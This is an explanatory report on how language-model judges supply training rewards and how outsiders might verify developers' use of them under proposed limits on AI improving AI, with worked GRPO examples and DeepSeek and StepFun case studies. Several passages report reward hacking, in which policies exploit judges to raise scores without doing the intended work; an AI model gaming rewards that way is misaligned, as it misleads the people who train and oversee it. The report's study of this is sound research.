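# AI judges as a source of training reward: what frontier developers disclosed from 2024 to 2026, and what outsiders can verify

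## How an AI judge produces a training reward

An AI judge is a language model that scores, ranks, or grades as pass or fail the output of another model. Developers increasingly use these verdicts to train new models. The verdict serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a number for each, and shifts towards whatever earned higher numbers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) dates the growth of AI feedback in training to late 2024 and 2025, though Anthropic had already trained a model on AI-written preferences in 2022.

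Developers use reinforcement learning late in a model's training. First comes pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and the developer's software improves the predictions by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The resulting model can continue text well but is bad at answering questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has only been pre-trained. Asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it names George W. Bush and then continues with text about gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to turn such a model into an assistant. In some of it, the model learns to imitate sample answers. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model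 on its own attempts, using a number for how good each one was, so it doesn't need sample answers.

### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and one complete attempt at a task, including reasoning and tool use, a rollout. In each training step, the policy writes several rollouts for each prompt drawn from the training set. The rollouts differ because the policy chooses words partly at random. Each rollout receives a score. The algorithm then changes the weights to make the tokens in better rollouts more probable and those in worse ones less probable, and the next step uses the updated policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, reports a step of 32 questions with 16 answers each, which makes 512 answers to score.

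The algorithm in that run was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second large network to predict how well the policy ought to do. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

In the basic version, every token of an answer gets that answer's advantage. Training raises the tokens' probabilities if the advantage is positive and lowers them if it is negative. The algorithm also limits the credit for changing a token's probability in one step and subtracts a penalty as the policy drifts from a reference copy.

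### Where the score comes from

The training loop is the same whatever supplies the score. For InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, the score came indirectly from people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt. OpenAI then trained a separate network on the rankings, so that the difference between two answers' scores matched the log-odds of a person preferring one to the other. Such a network is a scalar reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number without reasons. It is a borderline case worth distinguishing from an AI judge, because a network computes the reward but the judgement behind it may be wholly human.

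A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check. DeepSeek had its model put the final answer to a maths problem in a set format, so that a rule could compare it with the known answer, and it ran competition code against test cases. (It kept neural reward models out of these tasks because it had seen policies learn to exploit them.)

An AI judge can also work from an answer key. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 study from the data company Scale AI, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues gave a judge the policy's answer and a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model. They converted the judge's score out of ten into a reward between 0 and 1. When such a judge only has to decide whether two final answers agree, it works much like a fixed check in practice, although a model can misread an answer in ways that a string comparison cannot.

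A judge with a rubric, a list of written and often weighted criteria, does not need a reference answer. It can pass or fail each criterion and have software combine the results, or it can consider the whole list and give one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues tried both, and the overall score worked somewhat better. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, policies trained on the overall score beat those trained with a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer by up to 31% in relative terms. Their lead over policies trained with a judge that had a reference answer was small. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini both assigned the rewards and graded the trained policies, so some of the gain may come from a better fit to how that model grades. This probably does not explain all of it, because the rubric-trained policy also gained up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond,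 a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers.

The policy can also grade its own outputs. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) connect these "self-rewarding models" with newer systems that revise their rubrics as the policy improves. They warn of feedback loops when the policy and criteria change together. Lambert points out that models tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has nonetheless described a self-critique reward for Kimi K2.

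Some developers train a model specifically to judge and have it write an assessment before it gives a score. This kind of AI judge is called a generative reward model. A model-graded reward is any reward that comes from an AI judge's verdict, whether or not the judge uses a reference answer or a rubric.

### Why developers want judges

Fixed checks suit mathematics and code, but a short story or a market report has no single correct answer, and two good ones may have hardly a sentence in common. In a long agent task, the model plans, searches and uses tools over many steps. Software may be able to check the final state, but much of the quality depends on the steps taken to reach it. Several of the agent systems that Shan and Shao list therefore apply criteria to each stage, or to the plan and its execution separately.

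Marking every answer by hand would take a great many people. DeepSeek's training run for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, lasted 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers. At a minute per answer, one person would need about 44 working years to mark them, and specialist work would need specialist markers. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) addresses this shortage for rewriting search queries where quality depends on regulation and an institution's own terminology. It proposes that experts put a small, fixed amount of time into a rubric that a machine can then apply any number of times. A scalar reward model also saves labour, but Gunjal and colleagues object that it needs large numbers of comparisons and tends to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting.

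Training can also combine AI judges with fixed checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a review of rubrics, cites work in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone. It also cites work that uses rubrics to penalise spurious steps in mathematical arguments that happen to reach the right answer. So a developer that says it trained on verifiable rewards may also have used a judge.

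All of these are capability rewards, meant to make the model better at tasks. The same method can reward a model for refusing harmful requests, and Anthropic's 2022 work aimed to make models harmless.

### A rubric worked through

Suppose the prompt asks for a briefing to a city council on replacing the street lamps. The rubric gives 3 points for stating a total cost with a source, 2 for stating the main objection and 1 for keeping to a page. The policy writes four answers, and the judge passes or fails each answer on each criterion. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by 6, the weighted sum that Gunjal and colleagues use.

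| Answer | Cost (3) | Objection (2) | One page (1) | Score | Score − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | fail | pass | 4/6 | +0.17 | +0.45 |
| B | fail | pass | fail | 2/6 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| C | pass | pass | pass | 6/6 | +0.50 | +1.34 |
| D | fail | fail | fail | 0/6 | −0.50 | −1.34 |

The mean score is 0.5. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from that mean, is about 0.37. Dividing each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives the last column. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives this formula. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that one variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out this division, so it would use the column before. *RubricArmor* (2026) weights all criteria equally, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds negative weights for faults.

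Lambert gives the core of the update as a line of code. It adds up the log-probabilities that the policy assigned to an answer's tokens, multiplies the sum by the answer's advantage, averages over the answers and flips the sign. Training reduces the resulting quantity. Every token of answer C gets the same advantage of 1.34, whether it is in a weak sentence or a strong one.

The calculation uses only the judge's verdicts. The judge may have written a paragraph praising answer B's handling of the objection and criticising the missing cost, but the software reads only fail, pass, fail, which it converts to 2/6 and then to −0.45. A different judge with different reasons but the same verdicts would produce the same update. A lenient judge who gave the four answers 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.7 would also produce the same four advantages, because subtracting the mean removes the effect of higher scores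 overall and dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of their narrow spread. The judge's written comments affect the weights only if the developer also trains on them as text. Anthropic did something close to this in 2022, when it had a model criticise and revise its answers and then trained on the revisions.

The training update does not record whether a person, a test suite or a language model supplied the score, which makes it harder to establish afterwards how a model learned. A judge can still leave a trace by consistently favoring certain kinds of answers over a great many examples. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that such tendencies matter, since the choice of judge changed the trained policy even when the rubric was held fixed.

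Part of the appeal of long rubrics is that they make tied scores less likely. If all four answers earn the same score, every deviation from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Pass-or-fail grading often produces such ties on questions that are too easy or too hard. In its query-rewriting experiments, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* found that whether GRPO could train the model depended largely on how fine the reward scale was, not on correctness alone.

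### Who writes the rubric

Experts are unlikely to write separate rubrics for tens of thousands of training prompts, so a language model often writes them. Gunjal and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini a reference answer for each prompt and had them write 7 to 20 criteria. The judge was not given the reference answer. In a test on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, using a reference answer to write the rubric made more difference than having a human write it. Policies trained on machine-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the rubric writer had a reference answer and 32.0% when it did not. Policies trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%.

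*ARES* (2026) also automates question writing. Its pipeline turns raw pre-training documents into 100,000 question-and-answer pairs with weighted rubrics, across ten domains, and filters out invalid rubrics, unfaithful answers and questions that do not stand alone.

A poorly written rubric can make an AI judge less accurate than having no rubric. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges. GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time, which is below chance, with rubrics that a model had written from the prompt alone. In the study's improved method, a model proposes criteria after seeing eight sample answers. It then splits any criterion that more than two of the samples satisfy,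 on the reasoning that such a criterion is too coarse to separate the answers. The method removes near-duplicates and criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong one's, and stops after 15 rejected proposals. The average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to about 20, and accuracy rose to 73.3% in the best version, which also adjusts the criteria's weights for overlap.

In the reinforcement learning that followed, GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, and another OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged which criteria each rollout met. The policies were small models from Qwen and Meta. A single reward can thus depend on AI feedback from two different models.

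### Four uses of one judge

The same judge and rubric can be used in four ways. The first is to supply the training reward. *Autorubric* (2026) reports an experiment in which Google's gemini-3-flash-preview scored the rollouts of a small Qwen model, and those scores served directly as the reward for the model's updates.

A judge can instead supply preference labels by picking the better of two answers. Developers then use the labels to train a scalar reward model, or to train the policy without one through a method such as direct preference optimization (DPO). For its helpfulness reward, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair of answers four times, and trained a scalar reward model on the results. In this arrangement the AI judge is used only before reinforcement learning begins, so a description of the final stage alone would mention the reward model but not the judge.

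A judge used as a filter determines what stays in the training data. DeepSeek kept only the pairs on which the averaged verdicts showed a clear difference, so DeepSeek-V3 both labelled and filtered the data. Developers also use filtering without reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, the model writes many answers, a scorer picks the best, and the developer trains the model to imitate those. The judge's score then affects training only by determining which answers the model learns from.

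The fourth job is evaluating a model after training, which doesn't change its weights. *Autorubric* trained a Qwen model on Gemini's scores, then had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini grade new answers from the versions before and after training to check whether the improvement depended on using Gemini as the judge. Unlike rewards, preference labels and filtering, these grades don't count as AI feedback in training.

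Readers can seldom tell from a grading tool alone how it was used. HealthBench began as an evaluation, but Gunjal and colleagues used 3,500 of its prompts, with the physicians' criteria, for training. A developer who writes that a language model grades answers against a rubric may be describing any of the four uses, so readers have to find out what the developer did with the grades.

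## What an assessor has to show, and how to classify what a document says

If a law or treaty limited the use of AI systems to improve AI systems, a regulator would need to know whether a developer had trained on an AI judge's verdicts. Several groups have proposed such limits. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers supported the general idea in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories write that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on technical and regulatory means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask for a slowdown now. OpenAI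 and Anthropic endorsed the letter. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on developers to coordinate their pace.

*Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, says that in a collective slowdown, companies and countries would need a way to verify each other's compliance. There is no agreement yet on what to verify. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project on AI systems that improve AI systems, notes that experts have reached no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. Existing proposals also differ in what they would restrict, and a model-graded reward would violate some of them but not others.

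### What the proposals would restrict

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, comes closest to a direct ban. One of its four safety conditions is "No AIs improving AIs". The blogger starship006 (2024), who criticises this condition, quotes the underlying rule that AIs may not have "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". A developer could still let GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, correct typos, but could not have a language model train itself by optimising its own parameters. In the online discussion of the plan, ControlAI added that the rule covers only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than code written by people. A reader asked whether that would still cover nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT.

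On an ordinary reading, it would cover AI judges. A judge is a language model, so it was produced by optimisation, and its scores determine which way the policy's weights move. If a judge supplied most of the reward for a capability, its role would seem clearly major. The role is probably minor if the judge only checked whether answers were in the right language. starship006 expects any boundary between major and minor contributions to be either too restrictive to implement or too weak to be useful. The problem may be a little easier for judges than for coding assistants, because a regulator could set a maximum share of the reward.

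The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, would restrict both how much computing developers use and the development of new methods. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress before AI systems can automate AI research. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic involved). Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it would approve and monitor each run, and inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, for instance from a whitelist. Under that system, a model-graded reward would be legal if it were on the whitelist.

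*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has fuller legal wording and a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, a government would have to give an international agency all the training code, which would normally include the code that calls the judge. The definition of a training run covers reinforcement learning, and the same limits apply whether the reward comes from a judge or a test suite.

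The draft also restricts research into "Improvements to the methods used to create frontier models" where these would raise capability or efficiency. Those methods include data generation and reinforcement learning algorithms, so inventing a better judge would be restricted research. A developer that reused an old judging method would mainly have to watch the size of its training run. Prompting is exempt because it does not change a trained model's parameters. A rewritten rubric is harder to classify because it is a prompt for the judge, but the developer writes it to change the parameters of the model being trained. It probably counts as a training method.

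The bills before the US Congress are less relevant to AI judges. The House's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would authorise federal assessments. According to the office of its sponsor, Rep. Whitesides, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would monitor how AI systems "autonomously research and develop subsequent AI models". A judge that marks answers to questions people chose, against criteria people approved, is not doing that. A pipeline in which models also write the questions and rubrics comes closer, though people still set it up and decide what to do with the result. Another bill, S. 4656, lists "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems" among concerning model behaviours. Calling the marking of answers research and development would stretch the term.

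Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets safety rules, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The pause would apply regardless of the source of the training reward.

"Pacing the Frontier" does not define "automated AI development". The phrase follows a passage about automating AI research, so it most naturally means AI systems doing the work of researchers, and a model-graded reward would be at most one component of that. On a broader reading, the phrase covers any step in which an AI system replaces human labour in development, including the use of an AI judge in place of people who would otherwise mark the answers. A government that turned the request into a rule would have to choose between these readings.

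### Four claims of rising strength

"This developer uses AI feedback" is too loose a finding to test against any of these rules. An assessor can separate four claims, each of which takes more evidence than the one before:

- Claim A: some AI judgement entered training.
- Claim B: an AI judge's score served as a reward or a preference label.
- Claim C: that reward trained capability.
- Claim D: the judge was the model itself or a predecessor, and it supplied a substantial share of the reward.

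Claim A is very weak, because a developer can meet it by having once used a language model to discard garbled training examples. Claim B requires a link from the judge's verdict to the number used in the training update, or to the label on a pair of answers.

Claim C depends on what the reward was for. It needs separate proof because AI preferences can also train a model to avoid harm, as in Anthropic's 2022 work. Many cases will be mixed. For example, a rubric for medical answers might give points for the right diagnosis and deduct points for dangerous advice, and the judge would return one score for both. An assessor would have to see the criteria, and perhaps their weights, before calling that score a capability reward.

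Claim D describes the loop that most directly worries the letter's signatories, in which a model's judgements shape its successor and the successor may then judge the next model. The claim has two parts, one about the share of reward that comes from a model and one about that model's identity. A developer that took nearly all of its reward from another company's model could satisfy the first part but not the second. *A Narrow Path* would still treat that arrangement as an AI improving an AI. "Predecessor" also needs a definition. An earlier version of the same model clearly qualifies. It is arguable whether a judge that the developer built separately from the same pre-trained base does, so an assessor should record the relationship and not just a yes or no.

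To determine a judge's actual share of the reward, an assessor needs the scores from the training run as well as the weights in the configuration file. Suppose a developer gives equal weight to a judge's score and a format check, and four answers to one prompt all pass the format check, scoring 1 each. The judge gives them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the combined rewards are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.75. GRPO uses only the differences from the mean, and here they all come from the judge, although its nominal weight is one half. If the judge had given all four answers the same score, it would have contributed nothing to those differences.

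Each proposal requires an assessor to establish different claims. To apply ControlAI's rule, a regulator would need to establish claim C and the half of claim D about share. An inspector using MIRI's whitelist would need to establish claim B, to identify the method, and then get the details of how the judge worked. The House bill is concerned with whether a system "autonomously" developed its successor, which even claim D in full would not prove.

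### Five grades for what a document discloses

Most of the public evidence consists of documents developers wrote for other purposes. An assessor can place each document on a five-grade scale, separately for each of the four claims. The examples below come from an imaginary developer.

| Grade | What the document contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specific statement | The judge's role and the stage of training | "During reinforcement learning, an earlier model scored each report, and the score was the reward." |
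| General statement | AI feedback in training, without its role or stage | "We used AI feedback in post-training." |
| Implication | Facts that make a judge likely, without a statement that there was one | "Reinforcement learning on two million prompts improved the model's short stories." |
| Silence | Nothing that bears on the claim | "We post-trained the model with reinforcement learning." |
| Denial | A statement that the developer did not do it | "No language model scored any output during training." |

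In the example of implication, the assessor infers that an AI judge graded the short stories because fixed checks don't suit them and marking millions by hand would be expensive. This inference could be wrong, since the developer may have paid for human comparisons and trained a scalar reward model on them.

One document can earn several grades. The example of a specific statement is specific for claims A and B and for the identity half of claim D, but it does not cover how much of the reward came from the judge. DeepSeek's statement that it kept neural reward models out of R1-Zero's maths and code training counts as a denial for those tasks only. The scale measures how clear a developer is, not whether it is telling the truth, but a specific statement gives an inspector something definite to check against the training records.

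A document that doesn't mention an AI judge is not denying that one was used, because developers leave out most of what they do. They choose what to publish beyond what disclosure rules such as the EU's require. A developer may regard its reward design as a trade secret, or it may be writing a system card about safety tests, where a full account of training would be out of place. Developers that used no judge also have little reason to say so, so silence is common whether or not a judge was used.

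Silence about whether a developer used a judge is only weak evidence that it didn't, as a rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an assessor thinks it 80% likely, before opening a document, that the developer used a judge, and that 70% of documents from developers with judges are silent on the point, compared with 95% from developers without. Finding silence should lower her estimate from 80% to about 75% (0.56 ÷ 0.75). Silence would be much stronger evidence if the developer had to list every source of reward, because a developer with a judge could then stay silent only by breaking the rule.

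Research papers by a developer's staff need similar caution. Researchers try many methods that never reach a product, and they often use small models because the experiments cost less. In a Meta study, for example, Shen, Qiu and colleagues trained small Qwen and Meta models on rewards from rubrics that GPT-4o wrote. The study is good evidence that people at Meta knew how to do this, but it does not establish that Meta trained a commercial model the same way. For claims about a product, an assessor should normally grade such a paper as an implication at most. The grade rises if the researchers state that a named product used the method, or if the paper is the product's technical report.

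### The scale applied to Step-DeepResearch

The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) is one such report. In it, StepFun, a Chinese developer, describes how it trained an agent that searches the web and writes long research reports. The company started from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a pre-trained model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it further in three stages: mid-training (further training on text chosen for skills such as planning), imitation of sample attempts, and reinforcement learning.

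StepFun needed tasks with rubrics for the last stage, so it had a strong language model write a hidden summary of each task and a set of weighted criteria, then write the user's question to fit the criteria. Marking every report with a large model would have taken dozens of calls each, which StepFun considered too slow and expensive. Instead, it had a strong model mark a collection of reports and explain its scores, then trained a cheaper judge on the results. StepFun calls this the Rubrics Judge and writes that it "serves as the primary reward provider in this stage".

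The judge can find a criterion fully satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. StepFun noticed that strong models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, about the middle category, so it removed that category from the reward. A report that partly meets a criterion worth 3 points now earns 0 instead of 1.5. Partly committing a fault counts as fully committing it, so a report loses 2 points instead of 1 for a fault worth minus 2. The weighted total becomes the reward at the end of the agent's attempt, and PPO uses it to update the model.

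| Claim | What StepFun discloses | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A: some AI judgement entered training | Judges filtered data and scored reports | Specific statement |
| B: a judge's score served as reward | The Rubrics Judge's scores, after conversion, drove the PPO updates | Specific statement |
| C: the reward trained capability | The criteria concerned the quality of research reports | Specific statement |
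| D, identity: the judge was the model or a predecessor | The account of the reward design names neither the judge's base model nor the strong model that taught it | Silence |
| D, share: the judge supplied a substantial share | The judge was the primary source of reward in reinforcement learning | Specific statement, without a figure |

This is about as clear as disclosure gets, but claim D still fails because the judge's identity is undisclosed. The judge may have come from the same Qwen base as the agent or from an unrelated model. The grades also depend on how much of the document an assessor reads. StepFun's abstract mentions only a "Checklist-style Judger reward design", which on its own would be a general statement.

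Claim C concerns the purpose of the reward, and StepFun gives less evidence of its effect. The reward rose throughout training, so the agent learned to satisfy the judge, but its reports did not necessarily improve. Earlier versions scored well on ResearchRubrics, a public test with checklists, while human evaluators found that they piled up fragments of information without much analysis. In another comparison, human evaluators preferred the finished agent in 30 cases and a version without mid-training in 21, but this measures the benefit of mid-training, not of the judge.

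ControlAI's rule would almost certainly forbid this training. StepFun used 150 billion tokens in the first part of mid-training, or about 2.9 × 10²² FLOP at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is above the draft treaty's reporting threshold and below its ceiling for post-training, so this part would have been reportable whether or not StepFun used a judge. Inspectors would have received the training code for it, but they would have found the judge only if the reinforcement learning counted as part of the same run or was large enough to report separately.

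### Common misreadings

StepFun used language models as judges in many places, so its report has good examples of how a reader can misclassify them. The easiest mistake is to take an evaluation judge for a training judge. To measure the finished agent on ResearchRubrics, StepFun had a language model mark each criterion three times and averaged the marks. This judge kept the "partially satisfied" category that the training reward left out. Language models also marked a test of 40 finance and law questions. None of these marks changed the agent's weights, so a document that described only them would support none of the four claims.

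A reader can also mistake a data filter for a source of reward. In preparing its data, StepFun used one judge to check whether conclusions followed from the evidence and another to check whether questions matched their rubrics. A third compared pairs of reports and accepted a new one only if it had more depth without losing coverage. These checks are AI feedback, but they establish only claim A. StepFun also dropped any question that QwQ-32B, a Qwen model from the same base as the agent, could solve. QwQ-32B attempted the questions but did not grade answers, so it was not acting as a judge, and its close relation to the agent is not evidence for claim D.

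Another mistake is to treat one stage's method as the method for the whole pipeline. StepFun calls the Rubrics Judge the primary source of reward "in this stage", meaning reinforcement learning. In the two earlier stages, the model learned from text and sample attempts, with no reward. It would therefore be wrong to say that StepFun trained its agent mainly on AI rewards, or to conclude from the earlier stages alone that it used no rewards from a judge.

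A subtler form of the same error is to confuse the judge's training with the policy's. StepFun uses "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to describe how it trained the Rubrics Judge, but a reader who searched for that phrase might conclude that fixed checks had trained the agent.

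## What DeepSeek's reports disclose

DeepSeek has described the sources of its training rewards in technical reports since December 2024. In January 2025 it argued against using neural networks to reward reasoning, because policies learn to exploit them. By April 2026 it had given up scalar reward models and was using the policy to judge its own answers. The reports are uneven in detail. For example, they include the full wording of two judge prompts but not the number of answers the judges scored.

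### V3: a model that votes on its own answers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists two sources of reward for V3, a general-purpose model. DeepSeek calls one a "rule-based" reward model, though it consists of fixed checks, such as answer matching and test cases, and involves no language model. DeepSeek used these checks wherever it could because they are hard to manipulate.

The other source is a network that DeepSeek trained from fine-tuned versions of V3. The network checked whether the policy's answer matched the reference answer if the question had a free-form one, and assessed the answer without one otherwise, as in creative writing. DeepSeek trained it on preference data that contained both each reward and the reasoning behind it, and believes this made the network harder to exploit. Given this training, the network probably writes out an assessment before it scores, which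 would make it a generative reward model. But DeepSeek doesn't describe the output, so an assessor should record it as borderline.

DeepSeek provides clearer evidence about its use of V3 itself as a judge. The company first tested V3 on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two answers. V3 averaged 87.0, close to the best versions of GPT-4o (86.7) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (88.7). Taking a majority vote over six judgements raised V3's average to 89.6, with the largest gain on reasoning questions, from 84.3 to 89.2. DeepSeek then used V3's votes as feedback on open-ended questions while developing V3, following the approach of Anthropic's 2022 work. It credits the method with much better results in "subjective evaluations" but publishes no comparison with a version trained without it.

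That passage supports claim B. DeepSeek does not say whether the votes were used directly as rewards or as labels on pairs of answers, but the claim covers both. Claim C is less certain because DeepSeek refers to "alignment effects", and feedback on role-play or creative writing may improve an answer's quality, tone or caution.

### R1 and the argument against neural reward models

DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025 for its reasoning model R1. It trained R1's forerunner, R1-Zero, with only rule-based rewards. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company avoided neural reward models because they are open to "reward hacking" in large-scale reinforcement learning, meaning that the model being trained exploits flaws in the reward to earn high scores without doing what people wanted. The paper adds that retraining the reward model to fix those flaws takes a lot of computing and complicates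 the pipeline.

The paper's supplement has evidence for this. When DeepSeek trained with its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. The result shows that training on a reward for general helpfulness can damage a skill the reward doesn't measure. It is weaker evidence against other kinds of judge, because this one was a scalar reward model with no reference answer. A judge that compares a maths answer with a known solution has much less room for error.

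To keep rewards reliable, DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning, because their correctness is hard to determine. Software could mark all the remaining tasks: about 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles.

AI judgement still entered R1's training, first as a filter on fine-tuning data. Between two rounds of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 sample answers, about 600,000 of them on reasoning. It produced the reasoning samples by rejection sampling, which meant generating answers with the partly trained model and keeping only the correct ones. When a rule couldn't reliably compare an answer with the reference answer, DeepSeek gave V3 the question, the reference and the model's attempt. In the prompt, which it published, DeepSeek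 told V3 to analyse the attempt and then classify it as correct or incorrect. DeepSeek does not say how many samples V3 checked.

V3 also supplied the preference labels behind the helpfulness reward in the second round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also prints the prompt for this task. V3 had to write its own answer first, then compare the two candidates on helpfulness, relevance and concision, and choose one of five verdicts, from "A significantly better" to "B significantly better". V3 judged each pair four times, and DeepSeek shuffled the order of the candidates between judgements because judges tend to favour one position. DeepSeek kept pairs whose average scores differed by more than 1 and made sure that the preferred answers were not longer overall than the rejected ones, which left 66,000 pairs. Neither the prompt nor the account of the reward model gives the score for each verdict,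 so an outsider cannot tell how strict the cut-off was.

DeepSeek trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe, but it doesn't say who or what marked them. Keeping the two rewards separate still helps an assessor, because the helpfulness reward was meant to make answers more useful and so counts as a capability reward under claim C.

The second round ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that more steps risked reward hacking. If the second round used 512 answers per step, as the first did, the reward models scored at most about 205,000 answers. The true figure is probably lower, since the second round mixed general questions with reasoning questions. By comparison, rules scored some 5.3 million answers for R1-Zero.

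A short period of preference rewards may still have had a large effect. Over the second round, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, but only from 78.1 to 79.8 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test open-ended answers, using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers with another model's. DeepSeek took the format of its labelling prompt from Arena-Hard, so R1 learned from a judge whose instructions closely resembled those given to Arena-Hard's judge. Part of the gain may come from a better fit to those instructions.

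### The claim that R1 used no AI evaluation

In training R1, DeepSeek used V3 to judge some of the fine-tuning answers and to label the 66,000 preference pairs. A scalar reward model scored the answers during reinforcement learning, but it had learned its preferences from V3's judgments. One 2025 commentary on R1 wrongly claimed that DeepSeek used no evaluation by a language model at any stage of training.

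Readers can easily mistake R1's rewards for entirely rule-based because two statements in DeepSeek's paper concern R1-Zero. In the introduction, DeepSeek writes that the reward signal is "solely based on the correctness of final predictions", and a few pages later it explains its decision to avoid neural reward models. The rewards in R1's first round of reinforcement learning were also rule-based, apart from a bonus for sticking to one language, which software calculated by counting words. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, distinguishes the fixed rules used in the first round from the neural preference rewards used in the last.

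DeepSeek's denial is strong evidence about R1-Zero and reasoning tasks, but it doesn't apply to how R1 learned to write essays.

A language model can help build a reward without evaluating answers. DeepSeek had an older model, V2.5, write programs that generate test inputs for 7,655 contest problems. DeepSeek then discarded tests that correct solutions failed and kept those that caught faulty ones. V2.5 helped build this check but did not judge any answers, and the resulting reward was still verifiable.

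### DeepSeek-GRM: a judge that writes its own criteria

In April 2025, three months after R1, DeepSeek researchers published a method for judging answers that rules cannot mark. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model built on Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters. The judge works in four steps:

1. It reads a question with one or more answers and writes principles for judging that particular question.
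2. It writes a critique of each answer against those principles.
3. It gives each answer a score.
4. It repeats the whole process several times, with some randomness, and software combines the scores.

The principles differ between repetitions, so the judge assesses the answers slightly differently each time. Suppose someone asks for advice on a leaking roof, and the judge scores two answers four times, giving the first 7, 6, 8 and 7 and the second 7, 7, 5 and 6. A single judgement could have produced a tie or the wrong winner, but the totals, 28 and 25, favour the first answer. Totals also have more possible values than single scores, which makes ties less likely.

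Some of the repeated judgements will contain poor principles or careless critiques, so the researchers trained a second network, the meta reward model, to rate them. By default, only the higher-rated half count towards the vote.

Sampling several judgements per answer and combining them as votes improved the judge's scores slightly. Without the meta reward model, its average over four benchmarks rose from 69.9 with a single judgement to 70.6 with 8 votes and 71.0 with 32. The gain was largest on RewardBench, from 86.0 to 88.5. On PPE Correctness, the score rose only from 59.8 to 60.4, so the judge will often repeat the same mistake across all 32 votes. Voting also requires much more computation. With 512 answers per training step, 32 votes on each would mean generating 16,384 written judgements before the policy's weights could be updated.

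The RewardBench results also show that a judge can be smaller than the model it trains. The 27-billion-parameter version with 32 votes did about as well as a 671-billion-parameter version, which scored 88.4. An inspector searching a developer's computing records for an AI judge could easily overlook one that small.

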